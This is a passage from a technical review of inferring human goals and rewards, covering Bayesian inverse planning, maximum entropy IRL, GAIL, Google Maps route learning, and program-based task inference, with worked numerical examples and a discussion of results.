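The accuracy gap is weaker evidence about the two models of people than it seems. Bayesian IRL did no better than chance on two of the tasks, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute largely to its planning not having converged. They also ran a version that received the observed paths in advance, so it could focus its planning on the states that mattered. No real observer could do that, but by the same point this version ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS on all four tasks. SIPS also had an advantage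 because its own model of a person generated the imperfect paths in the tests. On paths from five real people, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in Doors, Keys & Gems and 73% in Block Words.

A small comparison with human judgement better supports its account of how people plan. Eight people watched ten paths, six of them flawed, through mazes with locked doors and guessed which gem the agent was after. Their guesses correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of the specially informed Bayesian IRL. In one maze, the agent picked up a key, went on, and then turned back for another key that it needed for the blue gem. People then switched their guess to the blue gem, and so did SIPS. Bayesian IRL still gave the yellow gem a high probability. It models errors as random at every step, which makes it fairly likely that someone will undo their own moves, and the corridor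 formula has the same weakness.

### Bodies, weight and falling blocks

The agents in these tests are points on a grid, but a person stacking blocks has two hands, and the blocks fall if nothing supports them. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, by Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), introduces GenEA, which adds a simplified body and a physics simulation to inverse planning. It gives a whole plan π a probability proportional to exp(−κ · C(π)), where C is the kinetic energy that the movements take and κ plays the same role as β. In one scene, the plan that takes the least energy uses one hand to remove a single red block, and the others fall into place. GenEA therefore gives this plan a higher probability than one that lifts the blocks separately.

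Sixty people took part in the experiment on goals. In 18 trials, they saw an agent's action on a set of blocks and judged which of two final arrangements the agent intended. In another 18, they saw the first and last arrangements and judged which of two opening actions the agent had taken. About half of the trials repeated others in different colours. GenEA's preferences correlated with the average human preferences at r = 0.88 across both kinds of trial. People also answered faster when GenEA favoured one option more strongly (r = −0.54).

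The same planner without physics did significantly worse, as did OpenAI's ChatGPT 5, which has since been superseded, and several rules based on the distances between blocks. The comparison between the two planners is the most useful because they differ in little else. However, the correlation measures agreement with people, who could all be wrong about the agent, and each trial offered only two answers. GenEA also starts from an exact description of the blocks and does not yet recognise them in video.

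### Letting a language model propose the model

Someone has to write down the states, goals and costs, and a version written for block towers does not work in a kitchen. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to do this work. Given a story and a question about someone in it, the model extracts what the person did and proposes which hidden quantities matter, such as a goal or a belief. It suggests a few possible values for each and estimates the probabilities that link them. The program then combines these probabilities using Bayes' rule.

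If the answer is too uncertain, AutoToM adds another hidden quantity to its model or goes back to an earlier event. It scores each version of the model by how certain its answer is, minus a penalty for complexity. AutoToM, which was built on the language model GPT-4o, correctly answered 80.93% of questions about people's goals and beliefs across five benchmarks. GPT-4o alone answered 63.39% correctly. Models specified by hand reached 82.68%, only slightly more than the ones AutoToM proposed automatically. GPT-4o is several generations old, so the gain over a current model may be smaller.

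The stopping rule is a weak point because it depends on how certain the program is and cannot check whether the answer is correct. With the paper's numbers, the program could stop in a worked example with two possible answers once one reached a probability of about 64%. If the language model has left out the quantity that matters, AutoToM can assign a high probability to an answer for the wrong reason. The researchers report that AutoToM sometimes misses relevant quantities, that it proposes irrelevant hypotheses, and that its probabilities can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar.

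Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues also take the probabilities of actions from language models, using models with up to 405 billion parameters. They tested their planner on MMToM-QA, one of the five benchmarks, which has 600 questions about videos of people looking for things in an apartment. The planner answered 81.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 75.5% for AutoToM and 93.0% for people.

### Learning how people pursue each goal

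*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) infers goals without a planner. It trains a separate imitation policy for each candidate goal, using demonstrations by people or programs pursuing that goal. Given a new, unfinished path, it compares the observed actions with those each policy would have chosen and picks the goal whose policy comes closest.

A recogniser can learn a person's habits from their earlier walks. Suppose someone can reach the grocery by going east and then north, or north and then east, and always goes north first because that route passes a park. Their office lies to the south-east. When they set off due east, a recogniser that uses only distance has no basis for favouring either destination. One that has learned the habit can infer that they are probably going to work.

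In a 9 × 9 grid version of this, all three variants of GRAIL recognised the goal perfectly from the first 20 to 40% of a path. A baseline recogniser based on learned action values scored about 0.3 to 0.5 on F1, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect. In another test, the demonstrators made pointless turns before each move. With six candidate goals and 30% of the path visible, the behaviour-cloning variant scored 0.84 and the baseline 0.57. When the paths were as short as possible, the baseline scored 0.87 and the behaviour-cloning variant 0.79, though a GRAIL variant with a different imitation method reached 0.92.

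Cloning needed seven demonstrations and about five seconds of training for each goal in the grid, compared with about 300 seconds for the baseline. But every test was simulated, using habits the researchers had written. The policies are also specific to the place where the demonstrations happened. If the council closes the park, the person will take the other route to the grocery, and GRAIL will mistake this for a trip to the office. A planner with an updated map would avoid that error. GRAIL also outputs a score rather than a probability, so its output doesn't show how much doubt remains.

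*Beyond Goal Recognition* (Mantik, Dann and colleagues, 2025) uses learned action values in Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each goal. It also infers other attributes of a person, including preferences and ability. Ability affects the goal inference because someone who wants coffee may avoid the short route if they aren't strong enough to open a heavy door. An observer who ignores this may take the detour as evidence that the person wants tea. The paper models ability with the Elo formula from chess, which gives a person rated 400 points below a task's difficulty a one in eleven chance of success. However, the system has to learn a separate set of action values for every combination of attributes it considers, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

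### When the true goal is not on the list

All of these calculations divide probability among the goals on the machine's list, and the true goal may not be on it. Suppose the person is thirsty and there is a water fountain next to the coffee at +3, but the list contains only tea and coffee. After the person takes three steps right, the machine's posterior for coffee at β = 1 is 0.998, even though the person never wanted coffee. More steps to the right make the error worse, because the calculation ends by scaling the probabilities on the list to add up to 1.

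Rescaling the probabilities also hides a poor fit. If a person paces right, left, right, left while on the phone, tea and coffee each end up with a probability of 0.5, the same as before the person moved. But before rescaling, the four steps have a probability of only 0.011 under either goal, compared with 0.0625 if each step were chosen by a coin flip.

One remedy is to add an "other" hypothesis, under which the person steps left or right at random. If its prior is 0.1 and tea and coffee split the rest equally, four steps of pacing raise its probability to 0.39, and eight raise it to 0.78. This doesn't help with the thirsty person, whose three steps right lower the probability of "other" from 0.1 to 0.04, because the coffee hypothesis predicts those steps very well. The "other" hypothesis helps detect strange behaviour, but people whose goal is missing from the list often behave in ways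 that look normal.

A robot can also learn less from behaviour that none of its candidate goals explains. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a robot estimates how rational a person's correction would be under the objectives it knows about. If the correction makes little sense under any of them, the robot hardly changes its estimate of the person's objective. This is similar to estimating β along with the goal. For the person on the phone, the best-fitting β is 0, which leaves the posterior equal to the prior. The method significantly reduced unintended learning from irrelevant corrections without impairing learning from relevant ones.

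*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the approach and describes its limits. A wrong goal may explain the behaviour well enough that the robot treats the mismatch as slight noise. This is more likely with a longer and more flexible list of goals, because one of them will nearly always fit. When no goal fits, the robot can't determine whether its list of goals or its model of human behaviour is wrong.

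The more ambitious approach is to generate new candidate goals while watching. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) extends SIPS in this way for a game in which an observer guesses the word that a player is spelling with a tower of lettered blocks. When the player puts "i" on top of "nk", the program completes the fragment and proposes "pink". It then tests the proposal by inverse planning. If the player next puts a "t" on the block that "pink" needs, the program drops the word, because that move would be wasteful for someone spelling "pink".

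The researchers gave 16 such scenarios to 100 people, each of whom saw half of them and could type any guesses they liked. They compared their method with a program that considered every English word the blocks could spell, between 145 and 807 of them. They report that their method was about as accurate with a fraction of the computation. Its guesses also overlapped slightly more with people's, scoring 0.33 to 0.36 against the program's 0.31, on a scale where 1 is identical. The overlap was greatest when the method kept only two hypotheses at a time. Misleading first moves tended to lead both the method and the people to wrong guesses.

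When the machine adds a candidate goal late, it must score that goal on everything the person has done so far. If the corridor machine adds water from the fountain to its list only after the third step, it should score water on all three steps. Water explains them exactly as well as coffee does, so with equal priors the posterior for coffee drops from 0.998 to 0.499, even though the machine has observed nothing new. The earlier posterior was so high only because the list left out water.

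This is easier in Block Words than in everyday life, because every answer is an English word and fragments of words are good clues. When the possible goals can't be taken from a dictionary, researchers have used language models. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes an earlier system, GOOD, which keeps a list of goals in plain English and adds or removes entries during a conversation. A language model simulates a user with each goal to estimate how likely the user's actual words would be. GOOD uses only dialogue, while the newer system, BALI, also uses the person's actions. Either can include water among the goals if the language model generates it, but language models are more likely to produce common goals than private ones.

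The list of possible goals matters most when a machine is used to detect wrongdoing. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues expect governments, armies and security firms to adopt mature versions of their technology, and warn about inferring "suspicious intent" in places where the police already single out certain groups. For example, a system whose only options are "employee" and "burglar" might watch a lost visitor try one door after another. Burglary explains this behaviour better than going to work does. Being lost explains it better still, but isn't on the list. Elhadad and colleagues recommend that people should be able to contest or override a goal that a machine has attributed to them, which may be the only way for the lost visitor to get the right goal considered.

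## Learning a reward function from demonstrations

A list of candidate goals can't cover every aim. Two people may drive to the same office, but one takes the motorway and the other drives ten minutes longer to avoid it, because they trade time against stress differently. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, names arrival time, tolls, directness and road surface among the things that a good route has to balance. There are infinitely many possible balances, so a program can't list each one as a separate goal.

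A reward function that balances several goals is hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where a driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and pedestrians, and may slightly prefer the middle lane. They could drive competently but did not believe they could write a reward function for driving well. Engineers often adjust such a function by hand until the behaviour looks right, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates it from demonstrations.

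### A reward made of weighted features

The simplest version assumes that the reward is linear:

r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + …

The features, φ, are measurable properties of a step, such as the metres walked or the metres of wet floor crossed. The weights, θ, measure how much each feature matters to the person, and a negative weight is a penalty. The total reward of a path is θ · f, where f lists the path's feature totals. With weights of −0.2 per metre walked and −1 per metre of wet floor, a 20-metre route with one wet metre scores −5. A dry route of 23 metres scores −4.6, so the detour is worth taking.

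The IRL problem is then to find the weights θ, given the states, actions, dynamics, features and some demonstrations. Many choices of weights still make the demonstrations optimal, including setting them all to zero, which is the degeneracy Ng and Russell identified. Each method therefore needs a rule for choosing among the weights that fit.

The designer's choice of features limits what the machine can learn. If the floor also has broken glass on it and no feature measures glass, the machine will attribute the person's detours around the glass to the water. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward differs from a weighted sum of the features by at most ε in any state, the learned policy falls short by an amount proportional to ε, so small omissions do limited damage. A designer could avoid omissions by giving every state and action its own feature. Those features can represent any reward,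 but they give the machine no basis for valuing a floor tile that the person never went near.

### Matching the demonstrator's averages

Suppose a person can reach the coffee machine by two routes that are identical except that one crosses a metre of wet floor. In 100 trips, the person takes the dry route 73 times, so the average trip crosses 0.27 metres of wet floor.

Abbeel and Ng's method works with such averages, which they call feature expectations:

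μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

Here E is the average over runs of policy π, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. Because the reward is linear, the expected total reward of a policy is θ · μ(π). A machine that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations therefore earns the same expected reward as the demonstrator, whatever θ is. If their feature expectations are within ε of each other and the absolute values of the weights in θ add up to at most 1, their expected rewards are also within ε.

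The algorithm has four steps:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

In the wet-floor example, suppose the first policy always takes the dry route, so its average is 0. The demonstrator's average is 0.27, so the demonstrator scores higher only if wet floor earns a positive reward. The best policy for that reward always takes the wet route, with an average of 1. No weight makes 0.27 better than both 0 and 1, so the algorithm stops. The machine can match the demonstrator by choosing the dry policy with probability 0.73 at the start of each trip. It then behaves correctly, even though the only reward it planned with was positive for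 wet floor. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee covers how well the policy performs, and that the algorithm may never recover the demonstrator's reward.

Step 4 takes the most computation because it solves a whole planning problem in every round. The number of demonstrations needed grows slightly faster than the number of features, and it quadruples when the permitted error is halved.

Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a driving simulator in which their car was always faster than the traffic. One of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, and they ran 30 rounds per style and picked a policy for each by inspection. They reported that the learned policies qualitatively matched every style. In the "nice" style, the demonstrator never hit another car, and the learned policy was in collision 0.01% of the time. In the "nasty" style, which meant hitting as many cars as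 possible, the demonstrator was in collision 11.7% of the time and the learned policy 13.3%. The weight on collisions was negative for the nice style and positive for the nasty one, because the method has no standard of good driving apart from the demonstrations.

### A probability for every path

Matching averages leaves a lot open. When a person is inconsistent, many different mixtures of policies have the same averages, and nothing in Abbeel and Ng's method favours a particular one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the probability distribution over paths that matches the demonstrated averages and is otherwise as even as possible. Evenness here means entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. When actions have certain outcomes, the result is

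P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible paths. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

To fit the weights, the learner maximises the average log-probability of the demonstrated paths:

L(θ) = θ · f̃ − log Z(θ)

Here f̃ is the average of the demonstrated feature totals. The derivative of log Z(θ) is the average that the model itself predicts, so the gradient is

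∇L(θ) = demonstrated features − expected features.

If the model predicts that the person crosses more wet floor than they did, the learner lowers the weight on wet floor. In this setting, L has no local maximum below its global maximum, so repeated small corrections lead to the best fit.

In the wet-floor example, let w be the penalty per wet metre, so θ = −w. The model's person takes the dry route with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 0, the model predicts 0.5 metres of wet floor per trip, against 0.27 in the demonstrations. The gradient is −0.23, and a full step in that direction makes the penalty 0.23. The model then predicts 0.44 metres, which is still too many, so the penalty keeps rising. It stops when the prediction reaches 0.27, at

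w = ln(73/27) ≈ 0.99.

The fitted penalty also gives predictions for choices the person has never faced. If the routes differ by two metres of wet floor, the predicted share of dry trips is 1/(1 + e^(−2w)), or 88%. For three metres it is 95%. If the penalty fitted from other trips were 0.2 per metre walked, the person should be indifferent between crossing one wet metre and walking about five metres further.

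These predictions depend heavily on the feature. Someone whose shoes are soaked after one metre of wet floor may not mind a second. A feature that records only whether a route has any wet floor fits the 100 trips equally well, but it predicts 73% for the two-metre choice instead of 88%. The estimate of w is also imprecise with only 100 trips. If the trips are independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to 1.44, which puts the two-metre prediction between 75% and 95%.

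As in the corridor, β and the cost affect behaviour only through their product, so we can't tell from the fitted 0.99 whether the person is distracted and hates wet floors or is careful and mildly dislikes them. Ratios between weights are more reliable, because the same β multiplies all the weights, but even the ratios depend on the model of the person being right.

### The work behind the formula

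A city has too many paths to list when computing Z(θ), so Ziebart and colleagues use two passes over the map instead. The backward pass starts at the destination and adds up the weights, exp(θ · f), of all paths to it from each place. These totals give the probability of each turn. The forward pass starts at the origin and uses those probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each place. The learner must repeat both passes whenever θ changes.

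The sum can also be infinite. Suppose every junction offers three onward roads and each road has a penalty c. The number of paths with n roads grows roughly as 3ⁿ, while the weight of each path falls as e^(−cn). If c is below ln 3, or about 1.1, long paths together outweigh short ones and the sum grows without limit. When actions have random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues also need an approximation, which assumes that chance has little effect on how people behave.

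The maximum entropy formula, which gives probabilities to whole paths, produces different results from the step-by-step formula used in the corridor. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first road. The step-by-step formula gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, but the split changes on the way back. The maximum entropy formula gives each route a probability of one third in both directions. However, if one of two equally good corridors has a pillar that people can pass on either side, that corridor contains two paths, and the formula makes the odd prediction that two thirds of people will take it.

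Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments. The researchers used 22 features to describe each route by its miles on each type of road and its number of turns of each kind. They trained the models on a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403, giving the models the origin and destination of each trip.

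| Model | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Step-by-step choice | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning looks for weights that make the demonstrated route clearly better than any alternative, which is hard when drivers are inconsistent. Even the weakest learned model beat the fastest route by 2.9 percentage points of distance matched, and maximum entropy did better by another 3.5. Because the same weights applied to every destination, the researchers could also use Bayes' rule, as in the corridor example, to guess where a taxi was heading from the first part of its route.

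### Imitation through a discriminator

Repeated planning takes a great deal of computation for a simulated human body with many joints, and few people could name the features that matter. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) ask why a machine that only needs to imitate should learn a reward. They prove that if a machine estimates a reward by a form of maximum entropy IRL, with no restriction on the reward, and then plans with it, the resulting policy visits each state and takes each action there exactly as often as the demonstrator. The machine can therefore try to match these frequencies directly, without first estimating a reward.

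GAIL trains two networks against each other. One, the policy, chooses actions. The other, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the demonstrator's. Its output D(s, a) is near 1 for steps typical of the policy and near 0 for steps typical of the demonstrator. The policy then improves by reinforcement learning that minimises log D(s, a) over its steps, so its behaviour becomes more like the demonstrator's. Training alternates between the two networks, and limits on the size of each policy update keep it stable.

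In the wet-floor example, the difference in reward between the two routes disappears as the machine learns. Suppose the machine starts by taking each route half the time. The best possible discriminator gives a wet trip 0.5/(0.5 + 0.27) = 0.65 and a dry trip 0.5/(0.5 + 0.73) = 0.41. The reward for a dry trip is then higher by 0.47, so the machine takes more dry trips. Once it takes 73%, the discriminator gives 0.5 to both routes and the difference in reward is zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, describes the same end point in general terms, with the discriminator outputting 0.5 everywhere. The machine therefore couldn't use the final reward to plan for two metres of wet floor. The earlier difference of 0.47 wouldn't help either, because it depended on how the machine was behaving at the time. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*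 (2021) describes a related method, adversarial IRL, that can recover rewards meant to still work when the dynamics change.

GAIL imitated demonstrators well in Ho and Ermon's tests on nine simulated control tasks, where the demonstrators were trained programs. On the physics-based tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. In controlling a humanoid body, it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never got above 60% of the demonstrator's performance. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target.

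GAIL reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but it still took about as many steps of trial and error as the demonstrator programs had needed to learn from the true reward. That is practical in a simulator, but a physical robot could break things, such as eggs, while it practises.

### Routes in Google Maps

A navigation service has a strong reason to keep a reward function rather than a policy. Requests have different origins and destinations, so a policy needs an entry for each combination of place, turn and destination. With 200 million places and three turns at each, that is about 10¹⁷ entries, whereas a reward function needs 600 million. The service can also compute the reward of every road segment in advance, store the results, and answer each request with a fast search for the best path.

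*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how Google researchers learned a reward function from recorded trips. Their road network had 200 million states. They took 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation from two weeks of de-identified navigation data, and removed trips with loops or poor GPS signals. The average car trip was 9.7 kilometres long and covered about 100 road segments.

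Most of the researchers' work went into reducing the computation needed for the repeated planning. They split the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. Merging each road segment that had only one exit with the next segment, and changing how they stored busy junctions, made training 2.7 times faster. They also introduced Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), which assumes that a driver chooses probabilistically among all routes for the next H segments, then follows the single best route. Setting H to 1 gives the step-by-step formula, and an unlimited H gives maximum entropy IRL. H = 10 worked best of the settings they tried, and it trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. The researchers suggest that drivers may weigh all the nearby options and only approximate the rest of the trip, an idea similar to the limited planners in Sequential Inverse Plan Search.

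The form of the reward mattered much more than the model of the driver. The table shows how often the predicted route exactly matched the driver's, as a share of car trips in nine metropolitan areas. Parameter counts are for the worldwide models.

| Reward function | Parameters | Step-by-step | Maximum entropy | RHIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.2% | 45.4% | 46.3% |
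| One weight per segment | 360 million | 49.0% | 49.2% | 49.3% |
| Network plus segment weights | 360 million | 49.9% | 50.1% | 50.3% |

The columns differ by less than one percentage point in every row, while moving from the simplest reward to the richest adds almost five points. The researchers call RHIP's lead over the next-best method statistically significant, but the p-values, 0.051 for cars and 0.122 for two-wheelers, are both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

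The worldwide model took the equivalent of 1.4 years of computing on a single graphics processor, with the work spread over many. It matched 49.6% of car trips exactly, compared with 42.8% for a baseline that combined travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns. The researchers report this gain of 6.8 percentage points as a 15.9% improvement relative to the baseline. They also report a relative gain of 24.1% for two-wheelers such as mopeds, but they had no worldwide data for them, and their detailed results cover only the nine areas.

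An exact match shows that the model predicts what drivers do, which may differ from what they would prefer. The trips came from people using a navigation app, many of whom were presumably following its suggestions. The learned weights also include corrections for map errors. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive correction for that segment. The correction improves routes in Nottingham, but it doesn't reflect drivers' preferences and would be useless in any other city. When the researchers applied one region's reward model to another region, its accuracy fell.

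### Language models as learners and as demonstrators

The same mathematics applies to language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the text. Training a model to predict the next token of human-written answers is behaviour cloning. To use IRL instead, a developer could choose features of whole answers and compare their averages in people's answers and the model's. If people cite two sources per answer on average and the model cites 0.5, the gradient for the number of sources is +1.5, so the reward for citing a source goes up. The model would then get this reward for citing invented sources too, unless another feature distinguished them from real ones.

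In text generation, the dynamics are known exactly, but planning is harder than on a road network. Many road routes run through the same junction, so the backward pass can reuse one calculation there for all of them. Two different openings never lead to the same text, so calculations can't be reused this way, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. A learner therefore has to estimate the expected features from sample answers and generate new samples as the model changes.

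IRL can also treat a trained model as the demonstrator and ask what its training rewarded. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning with a penalty, λ, for moving away from the original model. If the training reaches its optimum, the trained policy π and the original policy π₀ are related by

π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) · exp(r(answer)/λ).

Suppose the original model cites a source in 20% of its answers and the trained model does so in 60%. The odds of citing a source have risen sixfold, from 0.25 to 1.5. If the reward depended only on whether an answer cites a source, citing one added λ ln 6, or about 1.8λ, to the reward.

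This is the wet-floor calculation with a different starting point, and a badly chosen feature causes the same problem. If the training rewarded long answers, and long answers cite sources more often, the same shift would appear without any reward for citing. An auditor could distinguish a reward for length from a reward for citing by comparing answers of equal length. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, stress that even a perfectly known policy is compatible with a set of possible rewards under each of the usual behavioural models. An auditor with unlimited samples from the trained model would therefore still need to know something about how its developers trained it.

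## Stating the task and its steps in words or as a program

The person who gave the demonstrations would struggle to check a fitted reward function, which is a list of numbers, but could easily check a sentence such as "put the brown eggs in the café's carton, then close it". A machine can also turn such a sentence, or an equivalent short program, into a plan for doing the task in an unfamiliar kitchen.

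### What to keep from a recording

A video of someone packing eggs shows far more than the task. The packer pauses, scratches an elbow, and happens to pick up one brown egg before another. A task description should leave out these details and keep the end state (brown eggs in the café's carton), any order that matters (the carton has to be open first) and any constraint that applies throughout (no egg gets crushed).

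Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025) say in *Small Models, Big Results* that a good description of what someone did on a screen is faithful, comprehensive and relevant. It mentions only things that happened, includes everything needed to do the task again, and adds nothing else. What counts as comprehensive and relevant depends on the purpose. How long the person takes doesn't matter when packing eggs, but it is central when boiling them. Which cup the person used is irrelevant if any cup would do, but essential if the customer is allergic to milk and only one cup is clean. A single recording often doesn't show which case applies.

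### One step at a time, in words

Some vision-language-action models (VLAs) write down the next step before they move. A well-known example is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, which is also the model behind the egg-sorting test of Kareer and colleagues. It receives camera images o and a command c. It first predicts a short text w that names the next step, and then predicts the movements a from the images and that text:

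P(w, a | o, c) = P(w | o, c) · P(a | o, w)

Suppose the command is "pack the brown eggs for the café". The sequence might go like this:

| What the cameras show | Text for the next step | Movements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| closed cartons, loose eggs | open the café's carton | lift the lid |
| open carton, loose eggs | pick up a brown egg | reach, close the gripper gently |
| egg in the gripper | put the egg in the café's carton | carry, lower, release |
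| no brown eggs left outside | close the carton | push the lid down |

Engineers can train both parts by behaviour cloning if people label each stretch of a recording with the step it shows. The text makes the task easier because the movement part only has to carry out the current step, such as picking up an egg, whatever the larger job is.

In the formula, the movement part receives the text w but not the command c, so anything in the command that the text omits is lost. If the command says that the eggs are cracked and the text says only "pick up a brown egg", the robot has to notice the cracks from the images. The model also chooses each text from what the cameras show now, without ever writing out the whole plan. This helps when an egg rolls away, but not when a step leaves no visible trace. A robot that has salted the soup may see no change and salt it again.

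Errors also accumulate across steps. If the text for each step is right 95% of the time and each movement succeeds 95% of the time, a robot will complete a ten-step task without a mistake in about 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰). A robot that can recover from mistakes will complete the task more often.

### Programs as hypotheses

π0.5 gets the task from a command. Rational Inverse Reasoning (RIR), a method from Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, gets only demonstrations, between one and three of them, and has to work out the task. It represents each guess as a small Python program. The program takes a list of the objects in a scene and returns instructions for a planner, built from three kinds of statement: achieve this arrangement, do these things in this order, and maintain this constraint meanwhile. These cover the end state, order and constraints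 that a description should keep. Speed has no place in them.

One program in the paper goes through every object in the scene and adds "on the left" to the goal if the object is green or "on the right" if it is blue. Because the program selects objects by colour instead of listing particular ones, it also works on a table with different blocks.

A vision-language model proposes the programs, and a planner scores them. If the demonstration violates a program's instructions, the planner gives that program a probability of zero. If the packer uses the left carton, which carries the café's label, programs that specify "left carton" and "café's carton" both remain possible. A second demonstration with the cartons swapped rules out one of them, but repeating the demonstration with the cartons in the same places doesn't help.

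For the surviving programs, the planner works out other ways the person could have done the task, to compare with what they did. RIR scores each strategy with a quantity called free energy, which is low when a strategy has many cheap ways of carrying it out:

F = −(1/β) log(average of exp(−β · cost)),

where the average runs over sampled movements and an impossible movement contributes zero. Suppose β is 1 and the planner samples four movements for each of two strategies. All four work for strategy A, at a cost of 2 each, so F is 2. Only one works for strategy B, at a cost of 1, so F is 1 + ln 4, or about 2.4. RIR expects people to prefer A, even though B has the cheapest single movement, because A is harder to get wrong.

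RIR also favours more specific programs when they fit the demonstration. Suppose someone carries a mug to a coaster and keeps it upright. "Put the mug on the coaster" and "put the mug on the coaster, keeping it upright" both fit. If only 2% of the low-effort ways of moving the mug would happen to keep it upright, the demonstration is 50 times as likely under the second program. If 90% would, the ratio is only 1.1. Three such demonstrations raise the ratio in the first case from 50 to 125,000, so a few recordings can be enough to identify a constraint that nobody stated.

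RIR then gives the scores and the reasons for any failures back to the vision-language model, which proposes better programs. In a tidying task, the planner's feedback showed that one program had the two stages in the wrong order. The next round kept a program with the right order and added a requirement that utensils go into the cup upright. The model's stated reasons for the addition were common sense and the higher score it would bring. Relying on the score calls for some caution, because a constraint that held only by chance in three demonstrations can also raise it.

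Zandonati and colleagues tested RIR on 35 simulated tasks in which people moved coloured shapes around a table. In 25 of them the difficulty was mostly spatial, such as moving the largest circle to the bottom-right corner. The other ten needed more logic. In one, the circles belonged in the top-right corner if there was a triangle on the table, and otherwise the boxes did. The baseline used the same vision-language model and scene description and could revise its own answers, but it didn't get the planner's scores. The results table shows how often the resulting plans achieved the task in new scenes.

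| Tasks | Demonstrations | RIR | Without planner scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| With added logic | 3 | 24% | 14% |

Extra demonstrations helped RIR far more than they helped the baseline. This suggests that the baseline was limited more by lacking a way to weigh evidence than by having too little of it. The gap on the logical tasks is small relative to the reported errors and could be due to chance.

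The researchers also showed the demonstrations to 24 people and asked them to describe each task, excluding one who had misunderstood the survey. People were often wrong, but their answers were better than RIR's first choice. RIR matched them when it could give five answers and beat them when it could give ten, though the people had only one answer each.

### Goals inside other goals

*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for inferring the higher-level goals behind a person's actions. Someone chopping an onion, for example, may be making soup as the first course of a dinner. The method needs a hierarchical task network, which is a set of rules for breaking each task into smaller ones until only basic actions remain.

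In the behavioural model, a person chooses a recipe for each task and is more likely to choose one that takes less effort. They then carry out the steps in any order the recipes allow. The observer sees some or all of the actions so far but does not know how far through the plan the person is.

Adding up the probabilities of all possible plans would take too long, so for each goal the method divides the probability of the best plan that includes the observed actions by the probability of the best plan overall. In a simplified version, this ratio is exp(−extra cost), where the extra cost is the difference in cost between those two plans.

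For example, suppose a salad takes four steps without onion and seven with it, while soup takes eight steps and always includes onion. The person chops an onion. This adds three steps to the salad and none to the soup, so the ratio is e⁻³, or 0.05, for salad and 1 for soup. With equal priors, the probability of soup is 95%. A program that looks for the shortest plan containing that action would pick salad instead, because seven is less than eight.

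In tests on a simulated kitchen with more than 1,000 possible meals, the method identified the right meal more often than an earlier recogniser early in the plan (44% against 33% after 40% of the actions), but less often later (80% against 92% after 80% of the actions). Zhang, Ip and colleagues put more weight on how often the true meal was among the method's top three or five, where it did much better. The earlier recogniser gives only one answer, so that measure can't be used to compare the two. The plans came from programs that look for the most efficient plan, which favours the earlier recogniser and gives little evidence of how real cooks behave.

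Real cooks also do things that don't belong to the plan. When the researchers added one irrelevant action, pouring milk into a second pot, to a plan for spaghetti carbonara, the earlier recogniser inferred that the person was also making vanilla pudding. When the irrelevant action was instead adding spaghetti to a third pot, it found no explanation. The new theory allows for such actions but treats explanations that include them as less probable. Using it requires a planner that can insert extra actions into a plan. The researchers didn't have one, so they haven't shown that the method can handle irrelevant actions in practice.

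### Naming a wearer's goal

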